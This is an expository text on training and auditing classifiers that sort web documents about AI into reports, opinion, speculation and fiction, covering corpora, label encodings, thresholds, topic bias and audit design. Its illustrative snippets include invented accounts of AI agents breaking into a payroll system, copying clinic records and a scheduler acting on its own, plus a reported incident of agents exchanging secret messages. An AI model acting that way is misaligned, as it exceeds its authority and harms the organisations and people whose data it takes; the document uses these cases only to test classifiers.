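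In *MAVEN-Fact*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) labelled 112,276 events in this way. The text presents 94% of them as certain and only about 3% as things that possibly happened. Annotators agreed on 96.1% of a double-checked sample. If the sample had the same mix, they would agree on about 88% by chance, which makes the chance-corrected agreement roughly 0.68. The best model tested had an F1 of 0.96 on certain events, but no model scored above 0.50 on possible ones. The highest average F1 over all five classes was 0.48. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the imbalance will make speculation hard to detect for any program that learns mostly from assertions.

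Better event detection would help to separate the depot thought experiment from the news item. It would not separate the story from the news item, because Marit's narrator states that the scheduler moved itself just as flatly as the reporter does. It could also fail on a scenario:

> 14 March 2031. The second scheduler goes live. By Friday it has rewritten the loading rota, and nobody at Brennick can say why.

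This passage has no hedges. The writer may have called the scenario a guess only in the introduction, so the result depends on which part of the document the classifier reads. The other clue is the date, but it helps only if the publication date is available. A program could then flag documents whose events mostly take place after they were published. This would find many scenarios, but also conference programmes and novels set in the next century. If the crawl did not save the publication date, the passage will look like history once March 2031 has passed.

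### Attribution, evaluation and argument

News reports put the most important information first, followed by supporting details in decreasing order of importance, a structure that *Designing Transparency Cues in Online News Platforms to Promote Trust* (2021) calls the inverted pyramid. The depot news item follows this pattern. Its first sentence gives the event, the place and the night, and credits the operator. Crediting a source in the first sentence is typical. *Identifying Informational Sources in News Articles* (2023) used a program to find the sources in 9,051 articles. About half of the sentences drew on a source, and the first sentence was the most likely to do so.

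Working out who claims what in a text is harder than counting phrases such as "the operator said". *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) gives the example "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The writer asserts that the company said this, but only the company asserts that it is phasing out the routers. Murzaku and Rambow asked seven language models to identify each event, its source and the source's commitment to it. The best F1 was 0.79 for the writer's view, but only 0.25 for the views of people and organisations in the text. A frequent error was crediting the writer with somebody else's claim. Another error was treating some proposed actions as facts.

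The scoring was strict, since an answer counted only if the event, source and label were all correct. Newer models may do better. Some of these errors don't change a document's status, because a claim that a reporter passes on without objection counts as Reported anyway. Such errors do matter when the writer goes on to dispute the claim, or when the source is a character in a film.

Opinion essays depend more on evaluation and argument. A columnist might write:

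> I have run cold stores for twenty years, and no sane operator would leave that switch unguarded.

The writer offers personal experience as a reason and draws a judgement from it. *Fact vs. Opinion*, by Alhindi, Muresan and Preoţiuc-Pietro, used this kind of argument structure to tell opinion from news. One model labelled each sentence as a claim, a premise that supports a claim, or neither, and another classified the article from the sequence of labels. News stories made fewer claims than opinion articles and used more premises to support them.

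They compared this method with BERT, which could use every word. Both were trained on Wall Street Journal articles. On other articles from the same newspaper, BERT scored 0.99 and the argument method 0.94. On New York Times articles about defence, the argument method fell only to 0.91, but BERT fell to 0.79, probably because it had learned much about the Journal's subjects and house style. When Alhindi and colleagues trained BERT on ten publishers instead, it scored 0.90 on a newspaper it had not seen, and adding the argument labels raised this only to 0.91. Training on varied publishers thus gave most of the improvement on unfamiliar newspapers that the argument features had given.

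Small grammatical words, such as prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs, may also remain useful signs across publishers. In *Function Words as Stable Features for German Opinion Articles Classification*, Schmidt-Colberg, Burkard and colleagues (2025) studied 600 German articles on 299 topics and found that these words gave stable results when the topic or the publisher changed. These words depend little on an article's subject, so a classifier that relies on them is less likely to mistake a topic for a genre.

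### Addresses, tags and notices

The quickest way to recognise a column is often by its placement in the opinion section. Schmidt-Colberg and colleagues first found their opinion articles this way, and they recognised news agency reports by the abbreviations that publishers put at the beginning or end of the text. A web address may contain the word "opinion" or "fiction", and a byline may describe the writer as a columnist or novelist.

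Such evidence is patchy. Alhindi and colleagues cite an estimate that only 41% of publishers label their types of article, and those that do are inconsistent. *A comparison of stylometric and lexical features for web genre classification* notes that blog addresses usually carry little information about genre. Underwood reports in *How to find English-language fiction, poetry, and drama in HathiTrust* that less than 40% of the library's English-language fiction from before 1923 is tagged as fiction in its catalogue record. A missing tag is therefore weak evidence that a text is non-fiction.

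Fan-fiction archives are more reliable. On Archive of Our Own, where Piper and Zhou got their 9,948 fan-fiction stories, writers tag their work with its fictional world, characters and themes. A tag for a film about a murderous computer is strong evidence that a first-person account of a shutdown is invented, but not proof, because fans also post essays on the site.

Programs that extract the main text from a page often keep clues that are inside the article, such as an agency abbreviation or the words "to be continued". They can lose tags, bylines and section names, which are usually outside it, and a notice such as "This is a work of fiction", which may be in a footer. Corpus builders should save the address, title, date, tags and notices in separate fields before cleaning the page, because the page may have changed or gone offline by the time anyone tries to recover them.

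### Invented reports in perfect news style

To try to fool their classifiers, Piper and Zhou had GPT-4 write 100 made-up stories with many historical dates, social groups in place of individual characters, and no descriptions of bodies. A classifier trained on pages from recent books recognised none of them as fiction, while another, trained on folk tales and recent non-fiction, recognised 99.5%.

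Piper and Zhou conclude that such stories are still easy to detect with the right training data. The result is weaker than it sounds because every text in this test was invented, so a program that labelled everything fiction would have scored 100%. To show that the folk-tale classifier recognises invention, they would also have to test it on true accounts of similar length and style.

False news has no reliable style of its own either. *Variation between Credible and Non-Credible News Across Topics* (2024) compares 66 linguistic features in the two kinds of news and finds that the differences vary with the subject and are most striking in economic news. The classifier *FictoRoBERTa* has "fiction" as one of its labels, but the Hugging Face user bekushal warns that these labels refer only to writing style, not to factual correctness.

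The Brennick news item has a place, a time, a source and exact figures, and nothing in its wording shows that it is invented. A search for the depot would find nothing, which would be some evidence of invention, since fiction is full of names that seem to refer to particular people but do not, as Catherine Gallagher argues in work that Roland and So discuss. But a small real depot might also leave no trace online. Even proof that the depot does not exist would not show whether the item was a hoax, a satire or a short story written as a news report.

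Those possibilities call for different labels, and only the circumstances of publication can show which label is right. If the crawl kept neither the web address nor any notice, a classifier needs to be able to leave the status blank, as a careful annotator would.

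## Training a classifier and running it over a web corpus

A classifier can leave a document unlabelled only if its builders allow for that before training, when they convert the annotators' labels into numbers.

### Turning labels into numbers

Single-label classification needs separate classes for hybrid documents, which would expand CORE's 56 labels to 460 classes. Multi-label classification avoids this by predicting separately whether each label applies.

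The builders must also decide whether a document labeled with a subregister, such as News report, should keep the main label, Narrative. Suppose two of CORE's coders had called the column about the Brennick depot a news report and the other two an opinion blog.

| Encoding | Labels the program learns for the column |
|---|---|
| Single-label, one class for each combination | News report + Opinion blog |
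| Single-label, one class for all hybrids | Mix |
| Multi-label, subregisters only | News report, Opinion blog |
| Multi-label, main labels repeated | Narrative, News report, Opinion, Opinion blog |

With the labels in the order Narrative, News report, Short story, Opinion, Opinion blog, the third row becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and the fourth becomes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Under the first encoding, the column doesn't help the program learn what news reports look like, because the program treats the combination of labels as an unrelated class.

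The researchers who released CORE compared these designs using several kinds of neural network. The large version of BERT, with multi-label encoding and repeated main labels, did best, with an F1 of 0.68. Without the repeated labels, the classifier was precise but missed many cases. An earlier attempt, which relied on grammatical features and gave each document one register, had a precision of 0.269 and a recall of 0.286 on the full corpus. Encoding explains only part of that gap, since the two attempts also used different programs and label sets. Repeating the main labels probably also raises the score a little by adding easier labels to the test.

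In a cleaner comparison, Henriksson and colleagues kept the same model but put every hybrid into a single Mix class, and the average F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.72. The Mix class also doesn't show which categories a hybrid combines, so a developer could not use it to find columns about real incidents.

The two-part scheme fits multi-label encoding easily, with six questions about form and four about status. Where annotators left the status blank, all four status answers should be 0, so that the program learns to give such documents low scores. It may not learn this well, because the classifier tended to assign CORE's unlabelled documents to various registers anyway.

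### A ceiling near 0.8

The largest test of register classification so far is the multilingual version of CORE, which has 72,504 documents in 16 languages and uses the 25-class scheme. Henriksson and colleagues split the English, Finnish, French, Swedish and Turkish documents into 70% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for the final test. The other 11 languages had only small test sets.

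Their preferred model was XLM-R Large, an encoder with 561 million parameters. An encoder is a language model that turns a text into numbers instead of writing a continuation. The team fine-tuned it by continuing its training on labelled documents. Trained on all five languages together, it had an average F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.76 for models trained on one language each. English was the only language whose score fell, from 0.74 to 0.72, probably because Mechanical Turk workers had labelled the English pages, while trained annotators had labelled the rest.

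The model performed worse in languages it had not been trained on. When the team left one of the five main languages out of training and tested on it, the average score was 0.70. The average over the 11 small test sets was 0.66, with scores ranging from 0.51 for Japanese to 0.82 for Urdu.

Larger models did not score higher. A version of XLM-R with 3.5 billion parameters also scored 0.77, and Mixtral, a text-generating model with 47 billion parameters, scored 0.74. More data would not have helped much, since earlier work on CORE had found that learning slowed after 5,000 documents and stopped after about 10,000. The highest score, 0.79, came from training only on non-hybrid documents, and the team has not explained why. The labels are the most likely reason scores did not rise further. Trained annotators agreed with each other on about 80% of pages, and a classifier trained on their labels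 can hardly agree with them much more often than that.

These scores are micro-averages, which count every label equally and therefore depend mostly on common registers such as news. XLM-R's macro-average, which gives each class the same weight, was 0.71. For someone interested in fiction, the results for single classes are more useful than either average.

In the English CORE experiments, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was at least 0.90 for News report. Short stories were harder to recognise than song lyrics, but the classifier still identified most of them, which is encouraging for such a rare class. Opinion blogs are likely to be harder to classify than news because they often overlap with news reports and personal blogs, and most of the classifier's errors involved hybrid texts.

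Hybrids are about as easy to classify as other documents when a model is trained only on hybrids. Henriksson and colleagues got an F1 of 0.82 when they trained and tested only on hybrids, and 0.83 when they trained and tested only on other documents. A model trained on one group and tested on the other scored below 0.60. The main difficulty for a classifier is therefore telling whether a document has one register or two, as with a column that first reports an incident and then argues about it.

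### Why 0.91 is the wrong number for a crawl

Henriksson and colleagues also report getting much higher scores by removing documents with uncertain labels. They divided the corpus into five parts, trained on four and predicted labels for the fifth, and repeated this until every document had a prediction. A tool called Cleanlab then flagged the 24% of documents whose predicted and human labels differed strongly.

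| Test documents | Trained on all documents | Trained without uncertain documents |
|---|---|---|
| Without uncertain documents | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Uncertain documents only | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| All documents | 0.77 | 0.59 |

For crawled pages, 0.77 is a more realistic expectation than 0.91. Cleanlab compares predictions with human labels, which crawled pages don't have, so the difficult quarter can't be identified in advance and the classifier has to label it along with the rest. The 0.91 is also high partly because the team removed the documents on which a model and the annotators disagreed, then measured how well a model agreed with the annotators on the others.

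The team concludes from the bottom row that the classifier learns something valuable from uncertain examples, but the 0.59 is hard to reconcile with the figures above it. An F1 over all documents should lie between the scores for the two groups, weighted roughly by the number of labels in each. That gives about 0.78 for the model trained on all documents, close to the reported 0.77. The other model should also score about 0.78. It could score 0.59 only if the uncertain quarter of the documents had about three fifths of the labels. The first two rows suggest that keeping uncertain documents in training makes little difference.

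Pruning the uncertain documents would have removed many of the stories and columns that a developer studying fiction and opinion most needs to check. Documents with only a main label were among the most likely to be uncertain, and in the 25-class scheme a short story can have only the main label Narrative. Most documents labelled as editorials or news-and-opinion blogs were also uncertain, perhaps because the class is so small.

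### Which part of a document to read

BERT and XLM-R can process only 512 tokens at a time, or about 330 words of CORE text. About 60% of CORE's documents fit into one or two blocks of this size, while 6% need ten or more. The CORE researchers trained and tested BERT on blocks from different positions in the documents to find out which block to use.

The classifiers worked best on the opening of a document. A model trained on openings scored almost 0.10 lower in F1 when the researchers tested it on later parts of documents. Training on all the blocks of a document did considerably worse than training on openings alone. A second network that combined the predictions for every block scored 0.67, no better than using the opening alone. Henriksson and colleagues later tried an encoder with a 2,048-token input, and its average F1 was only about 0.01 higher than with 512 tokens.

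The researchers think that writers tend to show early on what kind of text they are writing, for example with a headline or a list of ingredients. The coders may instead have judged pages by their openings, in which case the classifier would be learning the coders' habits. The researchers consider this unlikely because a simpler program that used whole documents had scored 0.745. But that program had an easier task, because it classified only clear, non-hybrid documents. The coders also had good reason to stop reading early, since they were paid by the page, at $0.11 each.

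Either way, the finding concerns registers, and the evidence of whether a text is fiction, speculation or factual reporting can appear anywhere in it. Suppose a blogger writes 400 words on the dangers of automated warehouses and then tells the story of Marit and the scheduler. A classifier that reads only the first 330 words will label the page as opinion and never reach the story. If the page begins with the story and ends with "This is a work of fiction", the classifier will see the story but miss the notice. It would also miss a correction at the end of a news report.

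A project that needs the status could run the classifier on the first and last blocks, which at most doubles the work. It could also run it on every block and label the document Invented if any block scores high enough. This would find the blogger's story, but each block would add another chance of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly marked 2% of factual blocks as Invented and its errors were independent, it would mislabel about 18% of factual documents with ten blocks (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Long documents would therefore need a stricter threshold.

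A more exact method is to divide the page where its register changes. Henriksson, Hellström and Laippala (2025), in *Analyzing register variation in web texts through automatic segmentation*, repeatedly split documents in two, using a classifier to find the shifts. They did not need examples with boundaries marked by people. Such a method could separate the essay from the story on the blogger's page and give each its own label. It would not help with a one-line notice, which is too short to have a register of its own.

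### Clusters follow the subject

Clustering pages by their embeddings would avoid hand labelling, but the clusters that Wettig and colleagues made this way matched topics far better than formats, with a normalised mutual information of 0.46 against 0.13. Raising the number of clusters from 24 to 576 changed neither figure by more than 0.03, so finer clusters did not match formats well either.

The embeddings came from the same small model that the team later fine-tuned into WebOrganizer's format classifier, which works well. A model of this size can therefore learn to recognise formats, but before fine-tuning, its embeddings group pages mainly by subject. Training on labelled examples teaches it to distinguish stories from reports.

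Clustering is more useful after classification. Henriksson, Lundberg and Laippala (2025), in *Machine learning-based enrichment of social media*, labelled three million English, Finnish and Swedish pages by register and selected the blogs and discussions, including hybrids. They then clustered these pages and found themes such as cooking and handicrafts. Someone studying AI discourse could likewise cluster pages labelled as fiction to separate stories about machines from other stories.

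### Encoders, taught models and prompts

Researchers can fine-tune an encoder on human labels, as Henriksson and colleagues did, or ask a large language model to label each page. They can also combine the two approaches by having a large model label a sample of pages and training a small model on those labels.

WebOrganizer uses the combined method. It gave Llama-3.1-405B each page's text and web address, definitions of the 24 formats, and five worked examples of difficult cases. It shuffled the order of the formats each time, because an option's position can affect a language model's choice. The small model, with 140 million parameters, first trained on a million labels from a cheaper 8-billion-parameter model, then on 80,000 from Llama-3.1-405B. It learned from the larger model's probabilities as well as its first choices, so it could also learn which labels were uncertain.

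The small model's labels matched the large model's on 91.8% of test pages, and on 80.5% for its worst format. Without the first round of training, agreement on the worst format was 74.1%. Overall agreement dropped to 88.9% without web addresses, which is another reason to save the address when cleaning a page.

These figures cover only the 79% of pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident. They also measure how well the small model imitates the large one, not whether its labels are correct, so if the large model mistakes scenarios for fiction, the small one will learn to do the same and still score well. Even the large model assigned a page the same format only 97% of the time when the team changed the order of the options and examples.

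*Essential-Web v1.0* used the same approach, with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B as the teacher and a 0.5-billion-parameter model as the student. It measured how well each agreed with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a version of kappa that counts a match if the models share at least one label. On the paper's own list of document types, the teacher scored 0.86 and the student 0.83. On WebOrganizer's formats, the student scored slightly higher than the teacher, at 0.88 against 0.85. The test used no human labels, so it cannot reveal mistakes that all the models make.

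The student handled about 70 pages a second on one graphics processor, 50 times as many as the teacher's 1.4. Shorter answers contributed more to this speedup than the smaller model size did. With the original prompt and answers, the student was only 3.6 times as fast as the teacher. Cutting its answers from an average of 791 tokens to 51 increased its speed another tenfold, and removing the prompt added a further 40%.

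| Method | Agreement | Measured against | Processor-hours for 23.6 billion pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Large, fine-tuned on human labels | F1 of 0.77 | Human labels, 25 classes | Not measured |
| WebOrganizer's small model | 91.8% | Its teacher's confident labels, 24 formats | Not measured |
| Essential-Web's small model | Kappa of 0.83 | Two language models, 16 types | About 90,000 |
| Prompting Qwen2.5-32B directly | Kappa of 0.86 | Two language models, 16 types | About 4.7 million |

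The last figure is an estimate from the measured speed of 1.4 pages a second. The methods can't be ranked by their agreement figures, because the tests used different labels and judges. Only the bottom two rows are directly comparable, and between them a gain of 0.03 in kappa would require about fifty times as much computing.

Direct prompting has changed most since these studies. In informal trials, Henriksson and colleagues found that Aya-23-8B, a language model from 2024, did worse than fine-tuned encoders, although they cite other researchers who got good results with prompting. Current models are far more capable, so these trials are poor evidence of what prompting can do now. For billions of pages, a small model is still the better choice because it costs less, but a large one is affordable for a sample of 100,000.

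A developer can use an existing classifier to label the form of a text. No classifier exists yet for the status label, and the combined method seems the best way to make one. People would label a few thousand documents about AI, using some to write the prompt and keeping the rest for testing. A large model would label perhaps 100,000 more, reading each page in full along with its address and any notices. The developer would then train a small model on those labels.

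If the small model is given only the cleaned text, it will sometimes lack the evidence the label was based on, as with the Brennick news item. Its best output is then a middling score for both Reported and Invented, so that a sensible threshold leaves the status blank.

### How the threshold changes the labels

The choice of threshold can completely change a document's labels. For example, a multi-label classifier might score the Brennick column 0.66 for Opinion, 0.58 for Narrative, 0.44 for News report and 0.37 for Opinion blog.

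| Threshold | Labels for the column |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | Opinion, Narrative, News report, Opinion blog |
| 0.4 | Opinion, Narrative, News report |
| 0.5 | Opinion, Narrative |
| 0.6 | Opinion |
| 0.7 | None |

Every row uses the same document and the same classifier. At a threshold of 0.4, a search for news reports would return the column, but a search for opinion blogs would miss it. At 0.5, both searches would miss it.

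Henriksson and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one with the best micro-averaged F1. Myntti and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 for English in the HPLT corpus, and documents totaling about 70 billion tokens were labeled as both instructions and informational description. A higher threshold would produce fewer of these hybrids but leave more documents without a label.

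A threshold chosen this way suits the common registers, because they dominate the micro-average. Fiction is rare and may need a threshold of its own. Creative Writing makes up 1.9% of the corpus that Wettig and colleagues labelled. Suppose that the same share of pages is creative writing and that a classifier finds 80% of them while wrongly including 1% of all other pages. Its precision would be

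(0.80 × 1.9) / (0.80 × 1.9 + 0.01 × 98.1) ≈ 0.61

so about four in ten of the pages it labelled as creative would be something else. If a higher threshold cut the false alarms to 0.2% but found only 60% of the creative pages, precision would rise to about 0.85.

The best threshold depends on how the labels will be used. Someone collecting stories to study needs high precision and can accept missing some, while someone keeping stories about AI out of a model's training data needs high recall, even if the filter also removes some news. A project that publishes its labels should therefore publish the classifier's scores too, so that others can set their own thresholds without rerunning it.

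### Running it on the whole corpus

Laippala, Salmela and colleagues (2022), in *Towards better structured and less noisy Web data*, cleaned 524 million documents in 14 languages from Oscar, a widely used web corpus, before adding register labels. They dropped documents with fewer than 75 words and those with too many digits or foreign characters. One classifier then removed machine-generated pages, and a second deleted menus and other clutter line by line. The second classified 88% of lines correctly. Cleaning left 351 million documents.

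All four depot texts have fewer than 75 words, so this pipeline would discard them before they reached the register classifier. It would also discard most short forum posts, including the technician's post about the scheduler. The line filter could remove a fiction notice as clutter, so a project should save such notices before filtering. The classifier should run on text cleaned the same way as its training examples.

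The register classifier had an average F1 of 0.70 on newly labelled test sets, most of them in languages it had not been trained on. Its output for the full corpus looked plausible in most languages, with Narrative and Informational description the most common labels. But in Bengali, Hindi, Swahili and Urdu, it labelled the vast majority of documents Narrative. Laippala and colleagues suggest that how the data was collected or processed may be responsible.

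Part of this excess may be real. In the hand-labelled samples, 59% of Urdu pages and 51% of Hindi pages were Narrative and not hybrids. But those shares are well short of a vast majority. Urdu also had the highest test F1 of any language, 0.82, so a good score on a small sample did not guarantee believable labels across the corpus. Anyone who runs a classifier at this scale should also read a random sample of the pages it labels.

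## Checking the classifier on documents about AI

CORE's pages date from late 2012. A page about software agents that swap secret messages and break into a company was probably a story then, because almost nothing of the kind had happened. In July 2026, this happened at Hugging Face. A classifier trained on CORE may have learned to treat the subject itself as a sign of fiction. Its published F1 score would not reveal this, because the test pages also came from CORE.

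Researchers have known about this kind of mistake for years, though the studies below did not look specifically at text about AI. *Estimating Confidence of Predictions of Individual Classifiers and Their Ensembles* (2022) relays the example of a classifier that links the word "hurricane" with FAQs, which can happen when many FAQs in the training data are about hurricanes.

### Learning the topic instead of the genre

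Petrenz and Webber, in *Stable Classification of Text Genres* (2011), trained classifiers on New York Times news reports about education, editorials about defence and letters about medicine. One test set had the same pairings of genre and topic. In the other, every pairing was different, so the news reports, for example, were about defence or medicine. A classifier that had learned only genre would do equally well on both.

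A classifier that used the words in each article was among the best on the first test. On the second, it classified fewer than a third of the articles correctly, which is worse than guessing. It had apparently learned to label articles about medicine as letters. Thirteen simpler features, such as sentence length and the frequency of "I", were steadier, with 72.9% accuracy on the first test and 70.8% on the second. Adding the frequencies of 36 parts of speech raised accuracy to 87.1% on the first test but only to 72.5% on the second. Past-tense verbs helped on both tests, because news reports contain more of them whatever the subject. Plural nouns made the results worse, because their frequency depended more on the subject than on the genre.

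One remedy is to hide a document's topic from the classifier. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) does this by keeping common words and replacing rarer ones with their part of speech, so "hurricane" would become a noun tag. The result for plural nouns suggests that this reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Newer language models have the same weakness. Roussinov and Sharoff (2023), in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, sorted documents from six genres by 25 topics. For each topic, they trained one classifier on the documents least related to it and another on documents closely related to it, then tested both on other documents about the topic. With 1,000 training documents per genre, the average F1 of RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, was 0.95 after on-topic training and 0.79 after off-topic training. With 30, it was 0.77 and 0.52. Each genre's documents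 came from one source, such as Amazon for reviews, so the classifiers may also have learned to recognise sources, and their scores on varied web pages could be even lower.

Prompting a large model instead of training a small one does not solve the problem. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, gave language models a few examples of two genres and asked them to sort new texts. GPT-4o got 90.4% right when the examples shared the topic of the new texts, but only 68.8% when they did not. Telling it to ignore the topic and consider features such as tone, purpose and sentence structure raised the lower score to 76.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 84.4% to 75.6% when the topics differed, but recovered a larger share of its loss, reaching 82.0% with the added instructions.

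The prompts contained no definitions of the genres, by design, so adding good definitions may improve the results. Current models may also do better. A simple precaution is to use examples about AI for every label, including a news report of a real break-in and a story in which the AI does nothing alarming.

### Scores on somebody else's pages

Testing a classifier on a collection it was not trained on gives a better idea of how it will perform on a crawl. Kuzman, Mozetič and Ljubešić (2023), in *Automatic Genre Identification for Robust Enrichment of Massive Text Collections*, fine-tuned a version of XLM-R on the X-GENRE data. Its F1 was 0.80 on held-out pages from the same data and 0.68 on 272 English pages from another web corpus. The F1 of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, fell from 0.66 to 0.49. In a 2010 comparison that they cite, accuracy fell from above 0.85 to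 below 0.40. Newer models evidently transfer better, but a loss of 12 points is still large. The pages also differed in more than topic, so the whole loss cannot be attributed to topic bias.

The choice of test pages can raise a score as well as lower it. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, found that a fine-tuned genre classifier did very well on Croatian, Macedonian and Slovenian pages. They think this is probably because the people who built these test sets had removed the harder examples. The English test pages were a random sample. Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024), in *Multilingual text genre classification model X-GENRE*, report a macro-averaged F1 of 0.92 in English after post-processing, while the 2023 test gave 0.69 without it. If the post-processing sets aside doubtful pages, the 0.92 applies only to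 the remaining pages.

Small classes also make scores hard to interpret. The 272 English pages include one legal text and 64 pages of information or explanation, but a macro-average gives the two classes equal weight. A score for fiction means little without the number of stories in the test set.

### What 99.9% leaves out

Mitchins reports that the *TinyByteCNN Fiction vs Non-Fiction Detector*, published on Hugging Face, is 99.91% accurate on 15,000 validation samples. The fiction in the data is classic literature from Project Gutenberg and stories written by language models, while the non-fiction is textbook-style pages, scientific papers and articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. A program can tell a Victorian novel from a physics abstract by its vocabulary or spelling, without any evidence of whether the events are invented. Satrasala and Shah (2025) found in *Fiction vs Non-Fiction Genre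 Classification* that even simple readability measures can separate fiction from non-fiction very accurately.

The validation samples came from the same sources as the training samples, and the source list includes no memoirs, forecasts or film summaries. According to its documentation, the detector may classify journal entries and memoirs as fiction, and its confidence on journal entries was about 97%. It also performs poorly on narrative journalism. Among nonfiction, these three genres most resemble vivid accounts of AI incidents.

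Mitchins also tested the detector on 18 chosen samples, and it classified them all correctly. A detector that was right only 85% of the time would still get all 18 right about one time in twenty (0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05). The detector's confidence was lowest on a realistic story about a lighthouse keeper.

### Ten thousand documents about AI

Suppose a collection holds 10,000 documents about AI and a classifier gives each document one of four labels. The rows of the table show each document's true category, and the columns show the label the classifier gave it.

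| | Labelled report | Labelled opinion | Labelled speculation | Labelled fiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 5,640 | 80 | 40 | 240 | 6,000 |
| Opinion | 120 | 2,250 | 80 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Speculation | 60 | 140 | 600 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Fiction | 60 | 10 | 30 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 5,880 | 2,480 | 750 | 890 | 10,000 |

The classifier is right about 8,890 documents, or 88.9%, which would look excellent in a published paper. But it labels 890 documents as fiction, and only 400 of them are:

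precision for fiction = 400 / 890 ≈ 0.45

Counting the labels would put fiction at 8.9% of the collection, when its true share is 5%. Speculation would come out at 7.5% instead of 10%.

The classifier mistakes only 4% of the reports for fiction, but since the collection has twelve times as many reports as stories, these mistakes make up more than a quarter of the documents it labels as fiction. The F1 for fiction alone is 0.58. This weakness is less visible in the macro-averaged F1 of 0.78, and least visible in the micro-averaged F1 of 0.89.

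### Auditing a sample

In practice, nobody knows the true rows of such a table, so an auditor must estimate them from a sample. The auditor should first draw documents at random within each predicted label, for example 200 from each of the four. A simple random sample of 800 would contain only about 71 documents labelled fiction, too few to show which kinds of mistake are common among them.

Annotators then label the 800 documents without seeing the classifier's answers. The auditor should also shuffle the documents, because someone who reads 200 supposed stories in a row will soon guess the classifier's label. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) is a good example to follow. Two annotators labelled 600 sentences across four language models and two languages to check a sentence classifier on AI-written stories. They agreed on 79.2% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.74, and settled the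 others by discussion. An audit should report the original disagreements too, since they show which of the classifier's mistakes people might also make.

The auditor next fills in the confusion matrix, weighting each audited document by the number of documents it represents in the collection. In the example, each document labelled fiction represents about four documents, and each one labelled report represents about 29. Without these weights, the classifier's estimated accuracy would be 78% instead of 89%. The weights also let the auditor estimate that the true share of fiction is about 5%, though they don't correct any individual labels.

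Precision is easy to estimate this way. About 90 of the 200 documents labelled fiction would be fiction, which gives 45% with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Recall is harder to estimate, because many of the missed stories are among thousands of documents labelled report. On average, the sample of 200 documents labelled report would include two stories. The true recall is 80%, but the estimate would be about 90% if the sample happened to include no stories and about 68% if it included five. The auditor can narrow this range by drawing extra documents from those labelled report with the highest fiction scores and adjusting the weights to match.

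The auditor should report precision, recall and the number of audited documents for each class, and read the misclassified documents. If the factual reports mislabelled as fiction are mostly about agents that escape control, the classifier is probably relying on topic. If they are mostly first-person accounts on any subject, it is probably relying on narrative form.

### Paired tests

Paired texts can separate these explanations more cleanly. This invented pair keeps the topic the same and changes the register.

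> Forty software agents broke into the payroll system of Corran Freight on Sunday, the company said. Staff cut off the agents' access six hours later.

> The last of the forty agents reached the payroll system before dawn. It had never seen so many names. Behind it, the others were still arguing about the lock.

The second pair, also invented, keeps the register the same and changes the topic.

> A burglar copied the patient records of the Tarn Street clinic on Monday, police said. The clinic has written to 300 people.

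> An AI agent copied the patient records of the Tarn Street clinic on Monday, police said. The clinic has written to 300 people.

A good register classifier should give the first two texts different labels and the last two the same label. If the fiction score jumps when an AI agent replaces the burglar, the change of intruder must be the cause, because the rest of the wording is identical. The auditor should also make this swap in stories, because a classifier that recognises a story as fiction only when the intruder is a machine has learned to detect machines rather than fiction.

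One pair proves little, so the test needs a few hundred. Suppose an auditor swaps the intruder in 200 news items. Thirty of them change from news to fiction when the burglar becomes an AI agent, and four change from fiction to news. McNemar's test, which Kuzman and colleagues used to compare classifiers, considers only the items that changed:

(30 − 4)² / (30 + 4) ≈ 19.9

If topic made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, so 19.9 would be strong evidence of topic bias.

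Edited texts can have oddities that real pages lack, so the auditor should repeat the comparison with real news of AI incidents, stories about AI, crime reports and crime fiction. The documents in the four sets should be similar in length and date, or the comparison will partly measure those differences.

If the tests reveal a bias, the most direct remedy is to train the classifier on AI documents of every register. In Roussinov and Sharoff's experiment, training on real on-topic documents instead of off-topic ones improved RoBERTa-large's F1 by 16 points. Adding machine-written documents on the missing topic to the off-topic set improved it by only three points. The synthetic documents helped least where a topic occurred almost entirely in one genre, as law did in the news reports. Rebellious machines could likewise be confined mostly to one genre in a corpus from 2012, so finding real reports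 is worth the effort.

### Tests by year, by source and on machine-written text

Good average results can hide a decline over time. Petrenz and Webber found that the links between genre and topic changed substantially over the 21 years of New York Times articles they analysed, and AI has changed faster than most subjects. An audit should therefore give results by year of publication. If recall for reports about AI falls in recent years while recall for crime reports stays level, the likely explanation is that AI news has come to resemble the fiction in the training data.

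Breaking results down by source shows whether the classifier has learned to recognize registers or just websites. The builders should keep some websites out of training altogether and test on those. Story-detection models also have trouble with unfamiliar collections. In *ARGUS*, they reached an F1 of 0.78 on another team's test set, lower than on the paper's own test set.

Near-copies can also inflate a classifier's score when they appear in both the training and test data. One user in *AI Fiction in the Wild* asked a chatbot for versions of the same time-travel story in more than 30 conversations. If all the versions were posted on the web, a classifier trained on a few could label most of the others correctly.

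Machine-written pages need a separate test because they differ from human writing even within a single register. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a simple classifier that used only Biber's linguistic features to tell the two apart. Its area under the ROC curve was above 0.9 in every register tested, so it would rank a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human one over 90% of the time. *StoryScope* (2026) reports that AI-written fiction tends to have more linear plots, tighter causal links, and more openly stated themes. Roussinov and colleagues had to leave informational texts and instructions out of a test of machine-text detection because the machine-written imitations differed so obviously in structure from the originals.

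These findings show that machine-written text changes the features that register classifiers use, but they don't show how often this leads to a wrong label. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* offers more direct evidence, most of it reassuring. Its classifier was trained on human fiction to label how sentences describe space, and it also worked well on AI-written stories. The exception was the output of Mistral 3.2, especially in German. The training data contained no flawed text like this, and the classifier tended to label sentences as describing space when they didn't.

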